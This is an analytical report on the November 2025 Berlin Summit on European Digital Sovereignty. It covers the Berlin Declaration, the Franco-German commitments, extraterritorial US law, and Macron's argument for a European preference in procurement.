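# The Berlin Summit on European Digital Sovereignty, November 2025

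## What the Berlin summit was and why it was held

The Summit on European Digital Sovereignty was a conference that Germany and France held in Berlin on 18 November 2025. It dealt with Europe's dependence on foreign technology companies, above all American ones, for cloud computing, office software and artificial intelligence. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz and French President Emmanuel Macron gave the main speeches. All 27 member states of the European Union signed the non-binding Berlin Declaration that day, and companies promised new investment in Europe.

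The German and French digital ministries sent out the invitations. The summit took place in the Gasometer, a converted gas holder on the EUREF Campus, a business park in the Schöneberg district. The final running order is in the German ministry's (BMDS) *Programme* (2025). Three politicians opened the event at ten in the morning: Karsten Wildberger, the German digital minister; Roland Lescure, the French minister for the economy and finance; and Henna Virkkunen, the vice-president of the European Commission (the EU's executive) in charge of technology policy. The first panel discussed the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the EU's digital laws that the Commission proposed the next day. Half-hour panels on start-ups, cloud services and AI took up the rest of the morning.

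The program after lunch covered the planned European digital identity wallet, a speech by the Danish digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, and panels on shared open-source software for public offices and on competition in digital markets. Merz had a 15-minute slot at 15:45, and Macron had one at 16:00. Outside the hall, exhibitors filled six glass pavilions. In one, the German software company SAP and the French AI developer Mistral demonstrated AI for customer service and office processes, according to the ministry's advance press release, BMDS's *Summit for More Digital Sovereignty Starts in Berlin* (2025).

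The organisers deliberately weighted the guest list towards business. Six days before the summit, Thomas Jarzombek, Wildberger's parliamentary state secretary, told a committee of the German parliament that European products would reach a useful scale only if industry bought them as well as government. A summit about government computers alone, he argued, would therefore achieve little (Bundestag minutes, *Wortprotokollauszug der 11. Sitzung*, 2025). Civil society received 150 of the German side's invitations.

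### The main terms

In this report, digital sovereignty means the ability of a state, company or person to decide how to run its digital systems without undue reliance on outsiders. The governments in Berlin defined it more loosely and partly differently. In the *Berlin Declaration for European Digital Sovereignty* (2025), they described an ability "to act autonomously and to freely choose their own solutions", combined with foreign partnerships where possible. The German Federal Government's web page *Starting signal for a more independent Europe* (2025) says that digital sovereignty means "removing bureaucratic hurdles and creating practical rules", and that it does not mean self-sufficiency. The German description is more a policy programme than a definition, and nobody could use it to measure whether a country had become more sovereign.

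Cloud services are computing power, storage and software that a customer rents over a network. The supplier operates the machines, holds the data and has the technical means to cut the customer off. American firms such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division AWS dominate the sector, according to Ammon News' preview of the summit, *Merz, Macron to Push for European Digital 'Sovereignty'*.

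An extraterritorial law is a country's law that applies to companies or data abroad. European politicians usually have the American CLOUD Act in mind. The EU also passes such laws, including its data protection regulation, which binds foreign companies that serve people in Europe.

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is an EU competition law that puts special duties on very large platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. For instance, a gatekeeper may not rank its own products above those of its rivals. As an example of conduct that worried him, Jarzombek told the committee that a large American company, which he did not name, was changing its server products almost overnight so that customers would all end up in a single cloud. He compared this with the old practice of bundling Internet Explorer.

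The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It puts the strictest duties on high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applicants, and most of those duties did not yet apply when the summit met.

### Why governments were worried by 2025

European administrations had bought American software for decades, mostly without much thought about where it came from. Jarzombek told the committee that Germany's government spent a nine-figure sum on Microsoft licences every year. He also said he had asked someone the day before why their product ran on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and was told that somebody in the technical department had chosen it. In 2025, dependence on American companies began to look like dependence on the American government.

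Part of the problem was legal. US investigators had demanded emails that Microsoft kept on a server in Ireland, and in 2016 a federal appeals court sided with Microsoft. In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, the U.S. Department of Justice asked the Supreme Court to decide whether an American email provider must obey a warrant for messages that it controls but has stored abroad. Before the Court ruled, Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March 2018. The act added a section to the federal criminal code, the U.S. Code's *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records* (2018), which requires providers to disclose data within their "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is stored inside or outside the United States.

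The law would apply, for example, to files that a French town hall keeps in a data centre near Paris run by an American company.

1. US investigators seek a warrant or court order under American law. For the content of messages and files they normally have to persuade a judge that there is probable cause to suspect a crime.
2. They serve the order on the company, over which American courts have jurisdiction. No French court takes part.
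3. The company asks whether it controls the data. If its staff can retrieve the files from the French data centre, it does, and the location of the server makes no difference.
4. The company hands over the files or contests the order in court. An American judge can forbid it to tell the customer.

European data protection law restricts such transfers, so the company may be unable to obey one legal system without breaking the other. Encryption can help if only the town hall holds the key, because the company can then hand over only unreadable data, but many cloud services need readable data to work.

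The American government regards all this as ordinary. The U.S. Department of Justice argued in *Justice Department Announces Publication of White Paper on the CLOUD Act* that the provision "simply codified" how the law had worked before the 2016 ruling and gave investigators no new authority. It also said that the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime, obliges every party to have a similar power over providers on its own territory. This is a fair reply to the charge that the United States had created an unusual power. It doesn't help the town hall much, since the power exists whether it is new or old, and European governments have no comparable leverage over the companies that store most American data.

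On 10 June 2025, French senators questioned Anton Carniaux, the general counsel of Microsoft France, about data that the company receives through UGAP, the central purchasing body for French schools and town halls, as heise online's *Not sovereign* reported. They asked whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without explicit authorisation. "No, I cannot guarantee that," he replied under oath, in the translation given in *Legal Director confirmed* (2025). Carniaux and a colleague repeated the company's standing promise to challenge American demands for European data, according to Techzine's *As expected, Microsoft cannot guarantee data sovereignty in the EU*. Carniaux's answer acknowledged a legal risk, but did not show that any French data had actually been transferred to the United States.

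The other episode that European politicians kept citing involved the loss of a service rather than the loss of secrets. In November 2024 judges of the International Criminal Court in The Hague issued arrest warrants for Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and his former defence minister. On 6 February 2025 US President Donald Trump responded with an order imposing sanctions on the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. Such sanctions generally bar American companies from serving the sanctioned person. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider. *Life under sanctions*, an article on the website JusticeInfo, recounts these events.

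Microsoft disputed part of the story. Its president, Brad Smith, told reporters that the company had never ended or suspended its services to the court. A spokesperson had earlier told a German technology site that Microsoft and the court had been in touch from February onwards, and that the process had ended with "the sanctioned official" losing access to Microsoft's services. heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court* reports both remarks, which together suggest that the court stayed a customer while one man lost his account. Who switched off the account is unclear, because neither Smith nor the court would discuss the details. Microsoft's lawyers reportedly concluded afterwards that the company only supplies a technical platform and that customers must decide which employees may use it, so Microsoft would not step in again in such a case.

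For a government that buys software, the dispute over who disabled the mailbox matters less than the fact that a president's order against one official left that official without one. Encryption does not protect against this. The Open Source Business Alliance, a German industry group, called the case unprecedented and a wake-up call, and Jarzombek took it as a reason for Germany to try harder. In response, the court had by November become a customer of openDesk, an office suite built from open-source programs and coordinated by ZenDiS, a company owned by the German state.

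Trade was the newest worry. On 25 August 2025, Trump wrote on his social network that digital taxes and digital market rules "are all designed to harm, or discriminate against, American technology" (Butler, *Trump threatens tariffs on nations imposing digital taxes on US tech*, 2025). He threatened countries that kept them with "substantial additional Tariffs" on their exports to the United States and restrictions on exports of American technology and chips (Washington Examiner, *Trump threatens additional tariffs on countries imposing digital taxes*). He named no government, but the DMA was an obvious target. The next day, Commission spokeswoman Paula Pinho replied that the EU and its members had a "sovereign right" to regulate economic activity on their territory (Bloomberg Government, *EU Defends Digital Taxes After Trump Calls Them Unfair on US*, 2025).

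The threat about chips was more awkward than the threat of tariffs, which would make European exports more expensive, because a country needs advanced processors to build the data centres that would make it less dependent.

### From Toulon to Berlin

On 29 August, four days after Trump's post, the French and German cabinets met in Toulon for the 25th Franco-German Council of Ministers. At the press conference, Merz called European digital rules an expression of sovereignty and said "we are not going to accept threats". Macron went further, saying that if another country punished Europeans over those rules, he would regard it as coercion that required a response. Agence Europe's *Emmanuel Macron and Friedrich Merz reject any foreign interference* reports these remarks and Macron's admission that "we are dependent when it comes to cloud technologies".

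The summit was more than an answer to that one post, because the French and German governments also wanted to show that they could agree on something. They announced it as item 18 of the German Federal Government's *Deutsch-französische Wirtschaftsagenda* (2025), a long economic programme that eight working groups had prepared and that also covers hydrogen pipelines, batteries and space. According to the German Federal Government's *Together for freedom, security and prosperity* (2025), Merz presented the whole package as proof that "the Franco-German engine has started up again".

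Under the agenda, the summit was to mobilise investment, especially private capital, and use a forum of officials and company heads to stimulate public procurement, the buying of goods and services by public bodies. In neighbouring items, the governments promised to discuss extraterritorial laws during the revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act. They also wanted to bring openDesk and its French counterpart, La Suite numérique, closer together and spread both through public administration. They planned a joint proposal for simpler EU rules on AI, cybersecurity and data, and meant to use the summit to coordinate their views on which services the DMA should cover.

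The two governments also committed to developing a common definition of digital sovereignty and an open method for assessing how dependent their administrations and companies were. When they called the summit in August 2025, they had not yet agreed on what digital sovereignty meant. When a member of the committee asked Jarzombek in November how success would be measured, he spoke of better market shares for European products but gave no figure.

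Changes of government in Paris complicated the preparations. Anne Le Hénanff replaced Clara Chappaz, the French digital minister with whom the Germans had started work. Jarzombek conceded that this had made the programme hard to finalise. He also insisted that the summit was European, although France and Germany had initiated it, because a market of two countries would be too small for what they wanted.

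The summit took place one day before the Commission presented its package of changes to EU digital law. heise online's *European Digital Summit* interprets the timing as deliberate, because Berlin and Paris had already sent Brussels their largely coordinated requests. But the two governments had set the date of 18 November in August, so the timing may have been partly coincidental. During her visit, Virkkunen previewed the package for the ministers who had asked for it.

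### Who came and who did not

The published attendance figures disagree mainly because they count different things, and partly because some of them are forecasts.

BMDS announced beforehand that it expected more than 1,000 guests in total. After the event, the Chancellery still wrote that over 1,000 guests "were expected to attend". The Council of the European Union's *Summit on European Digital Sovereignty* (2025), a note that France and Germany sent to the other EU governments two weeks after the summit, puts the total at more than 900 participants from government, industry, research, civil society and the EU institutions. This is the better number because it is the only one that looks like a count.

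The figure of 23 refers to member states that sent a digital minister. It also began as a forecast in the ministry's press release, but the Chancellery repeated it afterwards as a fact. The 23 probably exclude the two hosts, since heise online's *Sovereignty Summit* refers to "23 other digital ministers" behind France and Germany. That would make 25 of the 27 member states. However, the Chancellery's figure could be either a real headcount or the unrevised forecast. *At the Sovereignty Summit, Europe Put Start-Ups on Stage* (Blankertz, 2025), an analysis written the next day, mentions only "most EU digital ministers".

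France and Germany wrote in their note that "nearly all" member states sent delegations, "often at ministerial level". "Nearly all" includes countries that sent a senior official, which are not counted in the 23. The figure of 27 is the number of governments that signed the Berlin Declaration. Since not every member state attended, at least one must have signed without sending a delegation. France and Germany did not name the countries that stayed away.

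Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the Commission, was the most prominent absentee from the programme. On 12 November Jarzombek told the committee that she would be a guest, alongside Merz and Macron, and called the three of them the highlight of the day. Two days later the schedule, *Summit on European Digital Sovereignty* (2025), did not list her, and neither did the final version. Virkkunen represented the Commission.

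The large American technology companies had no speaker on the main stage. The cloud panel consisted of executives from Deutsche Telekom, the French providers OVHcloud and Scaleway, and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the group that owns the Lidl supermarkets, together with the competition economist Cristina Caffarra. But the Bulgarian minister at the summit, Valentin Mundrov, also met Google's head of European government affairs in Berlin that Tuesday, and BTA's *Minister Mundrov in Berlin* (2025) reports that they discussed whether Google might build a data centre in Bulgaria.

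## What the 27 governments signed and what France and Germany promised

The summit produced two texts that are easy to confuse. All 27 member states signed the Berlin Declaration, which Austria initiated, while France and Germany announced a separate list of commitments. The EU's telecommunications ministers, who met on 5 December 2025, received a note about each text. Austria's note is the Council of the EU's *Declaration for European Digital Sovereignty* (2025), and the Franco-German note is *Summit on European Digital Sovereignty*. Each note omits the text that the other covers.

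### How Austria's text reached Berlin

MLex's *Digital sovereignty declaration signed by all EU member states* (2025) traces the Declaration to a meeting of telecommunications ministers in Luxembourg in June 2025, about two months before Merz and Macron announced the summit. That summer Alexander Pröll, the Austrian state secretary for digitalisation, consulted experts on what was then an Austrian charter. They included Michael Nentwich, director of the Institute of Technology Assessment in Vienna. The Austrian Academy of Sciences, which employs Nentwich, describes the consultations in *Austrian initiative* (2025).

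On 12 September Pröll brought representatives of all the member states to Vienna for a working meeting with Virkkunen. They settled the main points there, and governments also contributed in writing. In its note to the Council of the EU, Austria wrote that all member states had adopted the result "in the run-up to" the summit. The signed version is dated 18 November, and Pröll announced the signing that day on a panel in Berlin. The negotiations were therefore over before the summit began, which would explain how a government that sent nobody to Berlin could still be among the 27 signatories.

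Pröll later told the upper house of the Austrian parliament that all 27 digital ministers had signed. But the EU Member States' *Declaration for European Digital Sovereignty* (2025) lists some signatories who were not digital ministers. A deputy state secretary in the energy ministry signed for Hungary, and the head of the national digitalisation agency signed for Romania. Two ministers signed for the Netherlands. Wildberger and Le Hénanff signed for the two hosts. No head of government or finance minister signed, so the people who control national budgets made no promises in it.

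France and Germany also objected to part of the sentence stating the common ambition, in which the signatories declare that they want to strengthen Europe's digital sovereignty "in an open manner". In a footnote to those words, the two hosts cite conclusions that the EU's heads of government adopted on 23 October and call "instead" for stronger sovereignty and an open digital ecosystem. The footnote's English is garbled ("strengthened on open digital ecosystem"), and the drafters probably meant that Europe should strengthen *its own* open ecosystem.

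The change matters more than it seems to, because Austria's sentence makes openness a condition on how Europe may pursue sovereignty, which a government could cite to oppose a European preference in public buying. In the Franco-German version, openness only describes the technology that Europe ought to have. It is easy to see why France wanted this, but Germany's support is harder to explain, since Blankertz reported that Wildberger spent the summit insisting on "keeping the door open". The objection may have come late, since the news service Table.Briefings circulated an undated copy of the EU Member States' *Declaration for European Digital Sovereignty* with the same main text but no signatures and no footnote.

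### What it would take to break the Declaration

The signatories called their text a "shared political commitment" and stated that it was not legally binding. A government that ignores it risks embarrassment at most, and only if the breach is recognisable, so we should ask what a government would have to do to breach each main passage.

The governments defined digital sovereignty twice. They first described it as the ability to act autonomously and choose one's own solutions. In the next paragraph, they set out a "common understanding" that member states should be able to regulate their digital infrastructure, data and technologies, and that people, companies and institutions should be able to decide about digital systems "without undue reliance on external actors". A country can meet the first definition without fully meeting the second. If it runs every ministry on an American cloud, it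 may have chosen its supplier freely, and it can still regulate that supplier. It fails only on undue reliance, and the governments did not say how much reliance is undue. To clearly contradict the definition, a government would have to give up its power to regulate, for instance by promising the United States in a trade deal not to apply European rules to American platforms.

The signatories were firmer on protectionism. They denied twice that digital sovereignty means protectionism, and they wanted Europe to stay open to partners who share its values. A government that excluded all foreign suppliers from all public contracts would clearly breach the Declaration. One that excluded only American suppliers, and only from some contracts, would have a defence, because the Declaration names no country as a partner or a threat. It could argue that the American government no longer shared European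 values, or that the contracts affected Europe's security interests, which the Declaration mentions in the same paragraph as openness to partners.

The denial of protectionism was also easy to make, and people who wanted quite different policies were all willing to make it. The European Tech Organisations' *From Ambition to Action* (2025), which a group of technology associations published the day before the summit, contains the same words: "Digital sovereignty does not mean isolation or protectionism". An official in the French presidency likewise told reporters that the summit was not about "confrontation" with the United States or China, according to The Express Tribune's *Merz, Macron vow to fight for European digital 'sovereignty'*.

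The passage on data comes closest to an obligation. The governments wrote that Europe's most sensitive data should have "effective protection from undue external interference or extra European laws". This is plainly aimed at extraterritorial laws such as the US CLOUD Act, and the governments repeated most of it further down. On a strict reading, a health ministry would break this promise if it kept patient files with an American provider in a form the provider could read, because an American court could order the provider to hand them over.

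The text also allows a looser reading. The governments did not specify which data are the most sensitive or who decides, and a ministry could call a contractual promise from Microsoft effective protection. The instruments they listed may be useful, but none of them protects data from an American warrant. They are the identity wallet, common data spaces, regulatory sandboxes in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision, and a system that lets public offices in different countries exchange a citizen's documents.

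The Declaration addresses public procurement in its paragraph on investment. After noting that public funding has its limits and that Europe should explore other ways to unlock capital, the governments added that this "can also include targeted use of public procurement" to support the demand for European suppliers and their market share. This is the closest the Declaration comes to a European preference, but it only permits one. A government would not breach the Declaration by never giving a contract to a European software company, or by reserving half its contracts for European suppliers, as long as it could describe that reservation as targeted.

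Public purchasing was still an open issue a year later, even in Austria, which had started the process. On 20 November 2026 an alliance of Austrian companies that includes A1 Telekom Austria, Erste Bank and Vienna Insurance Group welcomed the progress made since Berlin and asked for digital sovereignty to become a fixed part of public purchasing decisions (Initiative Digitale Souveränität's *Ein Jahr „Europäische Erklärung zur Digitalen Souveränität“* (2026)).

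The governments said that open-source software, whose code anyone may inspect, change and run, "can play an important role", provided that it meets high cybersecurity standards and that reliable proprietary products complement it "where appropriate". They required proprietary software only to be reliable. This wording does not seem to rule out any purchase. A ministry could quote it to justify either keeping its existing Microsoft licences or replacing them with openDesk.

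In the Declaration, the governments also called self-sufficiency "neither realistic nor desirable". A government could violate that statement only by trying to make all its own chips, cables, operating systems and AI models, which no member state could afford. The same sentence sets a harder goal, the ability to act with autonomy "where it matters most". The only example given is protecting sensitive data. Elsewhere the governments listed fields that need long-term investment, including supercomputers, semiconductors, satellites, quantum technology, cloud and AI. They did not rank these fields, so the Declaration would not help a finance ministry with money for only two decide which to fund.

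The text contains no deadline or funding figure. The signatories added in brackets that its mention of shared European assets in AI and cloud computing is "without prejudging the negotiations on the MFF", the EU's seven-year budget. The text creates no body to check on progress, and the signatories said they would rather improve existing structures than set up new ones.

### How governments with different aims could sign one page

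The text is somewhat imprecise, as agreements among 27 governments usually are. The terms "undue", "targeted", "where appropriate", "when possible" and "where it matters most" each leave a decision to whoever applies it later. Most of the demands are also qualified. Europe should promote its own solutions but remain open to global partners, and reduce strategic dependencies but avoid self-sufficiency. The demands are often addressed to "Europe", which as a whole has no procurement office to carry them out.

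Suppose two member states are renewing the office software in their ministries. The first signs another contract with Microsoft. Its minister points out that the Declaration protects the freedom to choose one's own solutions and the benefits of working with global partners, and that email about road maintenance is not among Europe's most sensitive data. The second moves to a European supplier at a higher price, and its minister cites the market share of EU suppliers and the reduction of strategic dependencies. Both have kept to the text, so a company could not learn from either case whether the Declaration would bring it more customers.

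Blankertz wrote the day after the summit that the declaration catered both to people who wanted to promote the European economy and to people who wanted to avoid a serious confrontation with the United States. The hosts also disagreed with each other. In the days before the summit, Agence Europe's *Paris and Berlin want to work together* described their planned united front on EU legislation as an attempt to bridge "major differences between the two capitals".

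Pröll addressed the Austrian upper house on 3 June 2026, the day the Commission presented a package of laws on cloud services, chips and sensitive public data. Pröll (2026) argued that the text from Vienna and Berlin had formed the political basis for this package, and that Europe was now turning it into law. On this view, the declaration's vague wording matters less than the 27 governments' public acceptance of its aim, which made it harder for any of them to dismiss the Commission's proposals out of hand.

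He may be partly right, but his main evidence is the sequence of events. The signatories had asked that efforts "build on existing initiatives and frameworks" and had not requested a cloud law or any other new law. Pröll himself expected the governments to struggle over the balance between protection and openness, a question the Declaration had left aside, so acceptance of the aim was never the obstacle.

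In the same speech, Pröll said Austria's government had adopted eleven national measures, covering areas such as secure cloud infrastructure, trustworthy AI and procurement. It had also committed to sending parliament a progress report every six months, and had sent the first the week before. This commitment is specific enough that anyone can tell if the government breaks it. Pröll estimated that switching individual systems to sovereign alternatives would take three to five years.

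### The Franco-German list

France and Germany could make their own commitments more exact than the text all 27 governments signed, because they didn't need the other 25 to agree, and in some places they did. Digital Watch's *Europe ramps up bid for digital independence*, a summary of what the two governments announced, counts seven "strategic areas for action" but describes eight commitments, so either two of them share an area or one falls outside the seven. Africa News Agency's *Berlin Digital Summit* adds detail on several. The table combines the two accounts, and a dash means that neither gives an actor, a date or a sum.

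| Commitment | Named actor or product | Date or period | Public money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplify EU digital rules | – | 12-month delay for high-risk AI rules | – |
| Strengthen competition in strategic markets | European Commission, for its inquiry into large cloud providers | – | – |
| Set higher protection standards for the most sensitive data | – | – | – |
| Expand digital commons | A consortium with Italy and the Netherlands | – | – |
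| Support the rollout of the EU Digital Identity Wallet | – | – | – |
| Use more open-source tools in public administration | La Suite and openDesk | – | – |
| Make Europe a leader in frontier AI | – | – | – |
| Set up a joint task force on digital sovereignty | The French and German governments | Franco-German Council of 2026 | – |

The last column is empty. The only sum in either account is the roughly €12 billion that companies pledged, which the governments could not spend or force anyone else to spend.

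Several of the commitments were requests to Brussels, so a government could break them only by changing its mind and voting the other way. Le Hénanff announced on the morning of the summit that both governments backed a one-year delay of the AI Act's high-risk rules (Brandstätter (2025), in *12-month delay for EU AI Act’s high-risk regime*), but France and Germany could not grant the delay themselves. On competition, they welcomed an inquiry that the Commission had already decided to open, and in a joint paper they asked the Commission to apply the DMA to cloud services, as heise online reported.

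Digital commons are software, data and other digital resources that many parties maintain together and anyone may use. To support them, France and Germany were founding a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium with Italy and the Netherlands, a legal form that lets several member states run a joint project. In the Italian Department for Digital Transformation's *Italy, France, Germany and Netherlands launch EU consortium*, the Italian official Serafino Sorrenti said that the members would "co-invest in shared, open solutions" for AI, cloud services, cybersecurity and mapping. Jarzombek offered the expertise of two German public bodies, ZenDiS and the Sovereign Tech Agency. A partner that stopped paying or withdrew its staff would visibly let the others down, unlike a government that merely failed to use enough open-source tools.

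Two weeks later, France and Germany grouped the results differently in a note to the other governments, *Summit on European Digital Sovereignty*. The note gives secure cloud and cybersecurity standards their own heading, but doesn't mention the commons consortium, the identity wallet or open-source tools. France and Germany may have left these out only because the note is barely more than a page long, but the consortium was among their more concrete results.

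Half of the items on the list were already in the economic agenda of August 2025: simpler rules, competition, open-source tools and a definition of digital sovereignty.

France and Germany were more specific about their plans with individual companies. In a joint release published by BMDS on an intended partnership with Mistral and SAP, they described software that would sort invoices, check applicants' eligibility and help officials draft documents. They also planned a joint board to oversee the work.

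### The joint task force

In November, France and Germany promised a task force to write the definition they had promised in August. Its mandate was wider than the August agenda had foreseen. According to Digital Watch, the task force was to define what counts as a European digital service, develop indicators of sovereignty, and shape policy tools to strengthen sectors such as cloud services, AI and cybersecurity.

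The first of these jobs was the most delicate. A state that wants to favour European suppliers has to know which suppliers are European, and the obvious tests produce different results. A cloud service that a German company runs in Frankfurt, with German staff, on software licensed from an American firm passes tests based on where the company has its seat and where the data is stored. It may fail a test of whether the service would survive if the American firm withdrew the licence. Whoever chose the test would decide which companies could benefit from a preference, and the Declaration contained no guidance for the task force on this choice.

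Before the summit, Jarzombek could not put a figure on success. With an agreed set of indicators, a later government could at least tell whether its dependence had grown or shrunk.

BMDS later disclosed that its own officials had worked on the definition with officials from the German Chancellery and the Direction générale des Entreprises, the French economy ministry's department for business. No third member state took part, although the ministry described the Commission and the other member states as the definition's main audience. Those 25 states had all just accepted the words "in an open manner", which France and Germany had both rejected.

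The task force was also the only item on the list that had both a named actor and a deadline the two governments could meet on their own. It was due to report at the 2026 Franco-German Council, whose declaration the German Federal Government (2026) published on 17 July. The joint paper with its definition of digital sovereignty came out on 17 June, a month early.

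## Macron's case for preferring European technology

In Berlin, Macron asked the other governments to make European preference, a rule or habit of choosing European suppliers over others, Europe's "guiding principle", starting with public procurement. The Declaration only permits such a preference. *Macron urges Europe to cut reliance on US, Chinese tech giants* (2025), an Agence France-Presse report in Daily Sabah, contains much of his keynote.

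### The argument in Berlin

Macron said that "Europe doesn't want to be the client of the big entrepreneurs" or of the big solutions that come from the United States or China. He wanted Europe to design its own solutions. The subtitles of a short film about the summit by BMDS (2025) give the same line but don't mention either country.

He called this stance "a refusal of being a vassal". Under feudal law, a vassal owed his lord service in return for protection and could not freely leave. Macron had used the word for years. In April 2023, he told reporters asking about Taiwan that being an ally of the United States did not mean being its vassal. At the Sorbonne on 5 May 2025, he said there was no such thing as "happy vassalage", and that Europe had made "a very serious mistake" over the cloud. Clever Cloud, a French cloud company that stands to benefit from a preference for European technology,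 welcomed the speech in *‘There is no such thing as happy vassalage’* (2025). The metaphor assumes that Europe, like a vassal bound to a lord, cannot change suppliers. That is roughly true of a ministry whose files, logins and office software all sit with one American company, but much less true of one that rents a video-call service by the month.

Macron also said that if the Americans and the Chinese had all the champions, Europe might have "the best regulations in the world" but "we won't be regulating anything" (TRT World's *Germany, France push EU to secure digital sovereignty* (2025)). Taken literally, this is wrong, because Europe can regulate foreign companies that want to sell to its 450 million people. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the DMA. A weaker version of the argument is more defensible, which is that European rules are safer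 to enforce against European companies. Trump's threats in August had shown that enforcing them against American companies can bring tariffs or a loss of chips, a risk Europe doesn't run with its own companies.

Macron, who had by then been president for eight years, also complained that Europe had spent the past few years regulating "our domestic players", and said it had to innovate first. In a critical review of his digital policy published a month before the summit, the think tank Institut Thomas More (2025) described French and European regulation as the "new paradigm" of 2018 to 2021.

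Macron said the Chinese had "a Chinese exclusivity" and the Americans "a very strong American preference". At the press conference he added that everyone was allowed to play in Europe but that the EU alone did not favour its own companies, heise online reported. Chinese and American policies do differ in this way. American law has required federal agencies to favour American goods since 1933, but the United States belongs to the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement, which opens many federal contracts to European bidders, and the US Army runs its finances on SAP software. China has not joined that agreement. Reciprocity would therefore justify treating Chinese suppliers more harshly than American ones, but Europe depends mainly on American suppliers for cloud services and office software.

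Macron concluded that buyers should choose European products, though reports differ on when. According to heise online, he wanted them to choose existing European solutions for every digital purpose and treated this as a question of loyalty. Numeum's *Europe does not want to be the technological “vassal”* (2025), a summary by the French digital industry association, describes a preference in public and private purchasing "where quality solutions exist", but presents it as part of the summit's agenda and does not attribute the condition to Macron. He said that Europeans had "a fascination with non-European solutions", which a preference for European products would counter while helping European champions to grow (Hallam and Jones (2025), in *Germany news*).

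Macron admitted that European products did not exist for everything, and cited a failure that day at Cloudflare, an American company that speeds up websites and shields them from attack. The failure, around midday Berlin time, made ChatGPT, X and many other sites unreachable. Macron said it showed why Europeans needed to agree on security mechanisms together. The outage shows how much of the internet can depend on one company, but its cause was a faulty internal file, and a European company of the same size could make the same mistake. It is a reason to have a second supplier ready, wherever that supplier is based, because moving everyone to one European company would leave them just as exposed to this kind of failure.

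Macron's remarks on capital explain why he thought there were so few champions. In Berlin he called for deeper capital markets. Three months later, in a speech in Antwerp, he said that Europeans held nearly €30 trillion in savings, that too much of it was in bonds, and that about €300 billion a year left to finance the American economy (*Discours du Président de la République lors du troisième Sommet industriel européen*, 2026). If he is right, European savers are helping to finance American companies and then buying from them. This makes procurement look like the smaller part of the problem, because a government contract gives a young company revenue, but the company still has to find investors to build data centres. Bitkom, the German digital association, estimated that Europe's data centres had 16 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2024, against 48 in the United States and 38 in China,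 according to an Agence France-Presse report on SpaceDaily.

Macron drew applause when he turned to politics. He said nobody could delegate "the whole functioning of your democracy" to the Magnificent Seven, meaning Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla. Numeum reports that the debate also covered "cognitive sovereignty", which meant protecting the youngest from global platforms and controlling the content that shapes opinion. The concern is serious, but a preference in purchasing can do little about it, because governments do not buy the platforms teenagers use, such as Instagram. Here the French needed rules for platforms, including the American ones. They also needed fair competition, which can conflict with preference, although Numeum lists the two together as though they were compatible. A rule that favours a European cloud company makes competition less equal unless,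 as Macron thought, foreign subsidies and preferences had already distorted it.

### What his ministers added

Lescure was the most specific of the French speakers. He wanted European preference in regulation as well as in public procurement, and he put more weight than Wildberger on enforcing the DMA and the Digital Services Act, the EU law on illegal and harmful content online. He also said there were providers that Europe could not allow to perform important functions, for instance in the financial market. According to heise online, he gave assurances that none of this meant a general exclusion of American companies. Numeum quotes him calling for the "earmarking of public orders", which is stronger than a preference because buyers do not consider outside offers for earmarked orders.

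The two junior ministers were more cautious in the statements BMDS released that morning. David Amiel, responsible for the civil service and state reform, supported "a European preference in procurement for high-performing public services". Le Hénanff called digital sovereignty a responsibility and asked for support for a strong European digital ecosystem, but her statement does not mention preference.

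### SecNumCloud and the European cloud certificate

France already had a rule of this kind, though it justified it on security grounds. Since 2016 the national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, has awarded a label called SecNumCloud to cloud services. Most of the label's several hundred requirements are technical and cover matters such as encryption, building access and incident handling. In 2022 ANSSI added requirements to protect data from extraterritorial law. The provider must have its seat in the EU, and keep and process its customers' data there. No single shareholder from outside the EU may hold more than 24 per cent of the provider, and all such shareholders together no more than 39 per cent. A foreign company may supply the software but must have no means of reaching the data.

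These conditions are meant to prevent American investigators from using a warrant to obtain a French town hall's files. The investigators can serve the warrant on the company that wrote the software, but that company does not have the files and cannot retrieve them. Since 2021 the French government has told its departments to use services with this level of protection when they put particularly sensitive data on a commercial cloud, and a May 2024 law made much of that instruction legally binding, with exceptions.

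The SecNumCloud label does not require European technology. In December 2025, ANSSI granted it to S3NS, a subsidiary of the French defence company Thales that runs Google's cloud software in French data centres. French staff control the machines, so the data should be safe from an American court. If Washington forbade Google to supply updates, S3NS could keep operating for a while, but its software would become outdated and less secure. SecNumCloud therefore protects well against American demands for data, the danger that Microsoft's lawyer acknowledged in the French senate. It protects less well against the loss of an American service, which Karim Khan experienced when he lost his mailbox. It also does little to advance the aim of designing "our own solutions".

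France spent years trying to get the same protection into European law. In 2019 the Commission asked ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to draft a common security certificate for cloud services. France, supported by Italy and Spain, wanted the highest level of the certificate to require immunity from foreign law, and later drafts included this requirement. The Netherlands, Sweden, Ireland and several other member states objected that a technical certificate should not be used to settle a political question, and that the requirement would exclude the providers most of their companies used. American technology companies also lobbied against it.

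France persisted with the immunity demand partly to protect SecNumCloud. Under the EU's Cybersecurity Act, a European certificate replaces national schemes that cover the same services, so a certificate without the demand could have ended SecNumCloud in its existing form. A March 2024 draft dropped the demand. Companies including Deutsche Telekom, Orange and Airbus protested, France would not accept the draft, and the EU still had no cloud certificate when Macron spoke in Berlin.

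### When the European product is worse

The case for preference depends heavily on the phrase "where quality solutions exist". If a European document system is as good as an American one and no more expensive, a preference changes a ministry's choice only when the ministry would otherwise have overlooked the European system. Macron's "fascination" remark implies that this happens often, and Jarzombek's story of the technical department that had picked Azure without much thought suggests he has a point. In such cases the preference costs little beyond the expense of switching.

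Under this condition, a ministry buys the American system if the European one is slower or costs a fifth more. The European supplier then loses revenue it might have used to improve its product. A preference meant to build up European champions therefore has to cover some products that are not yet as good. Taxpayers pay any higher price, and officials and the people they serve have to put up with any lower quality. When a private company follows the rule, its customers or shareholders pay.

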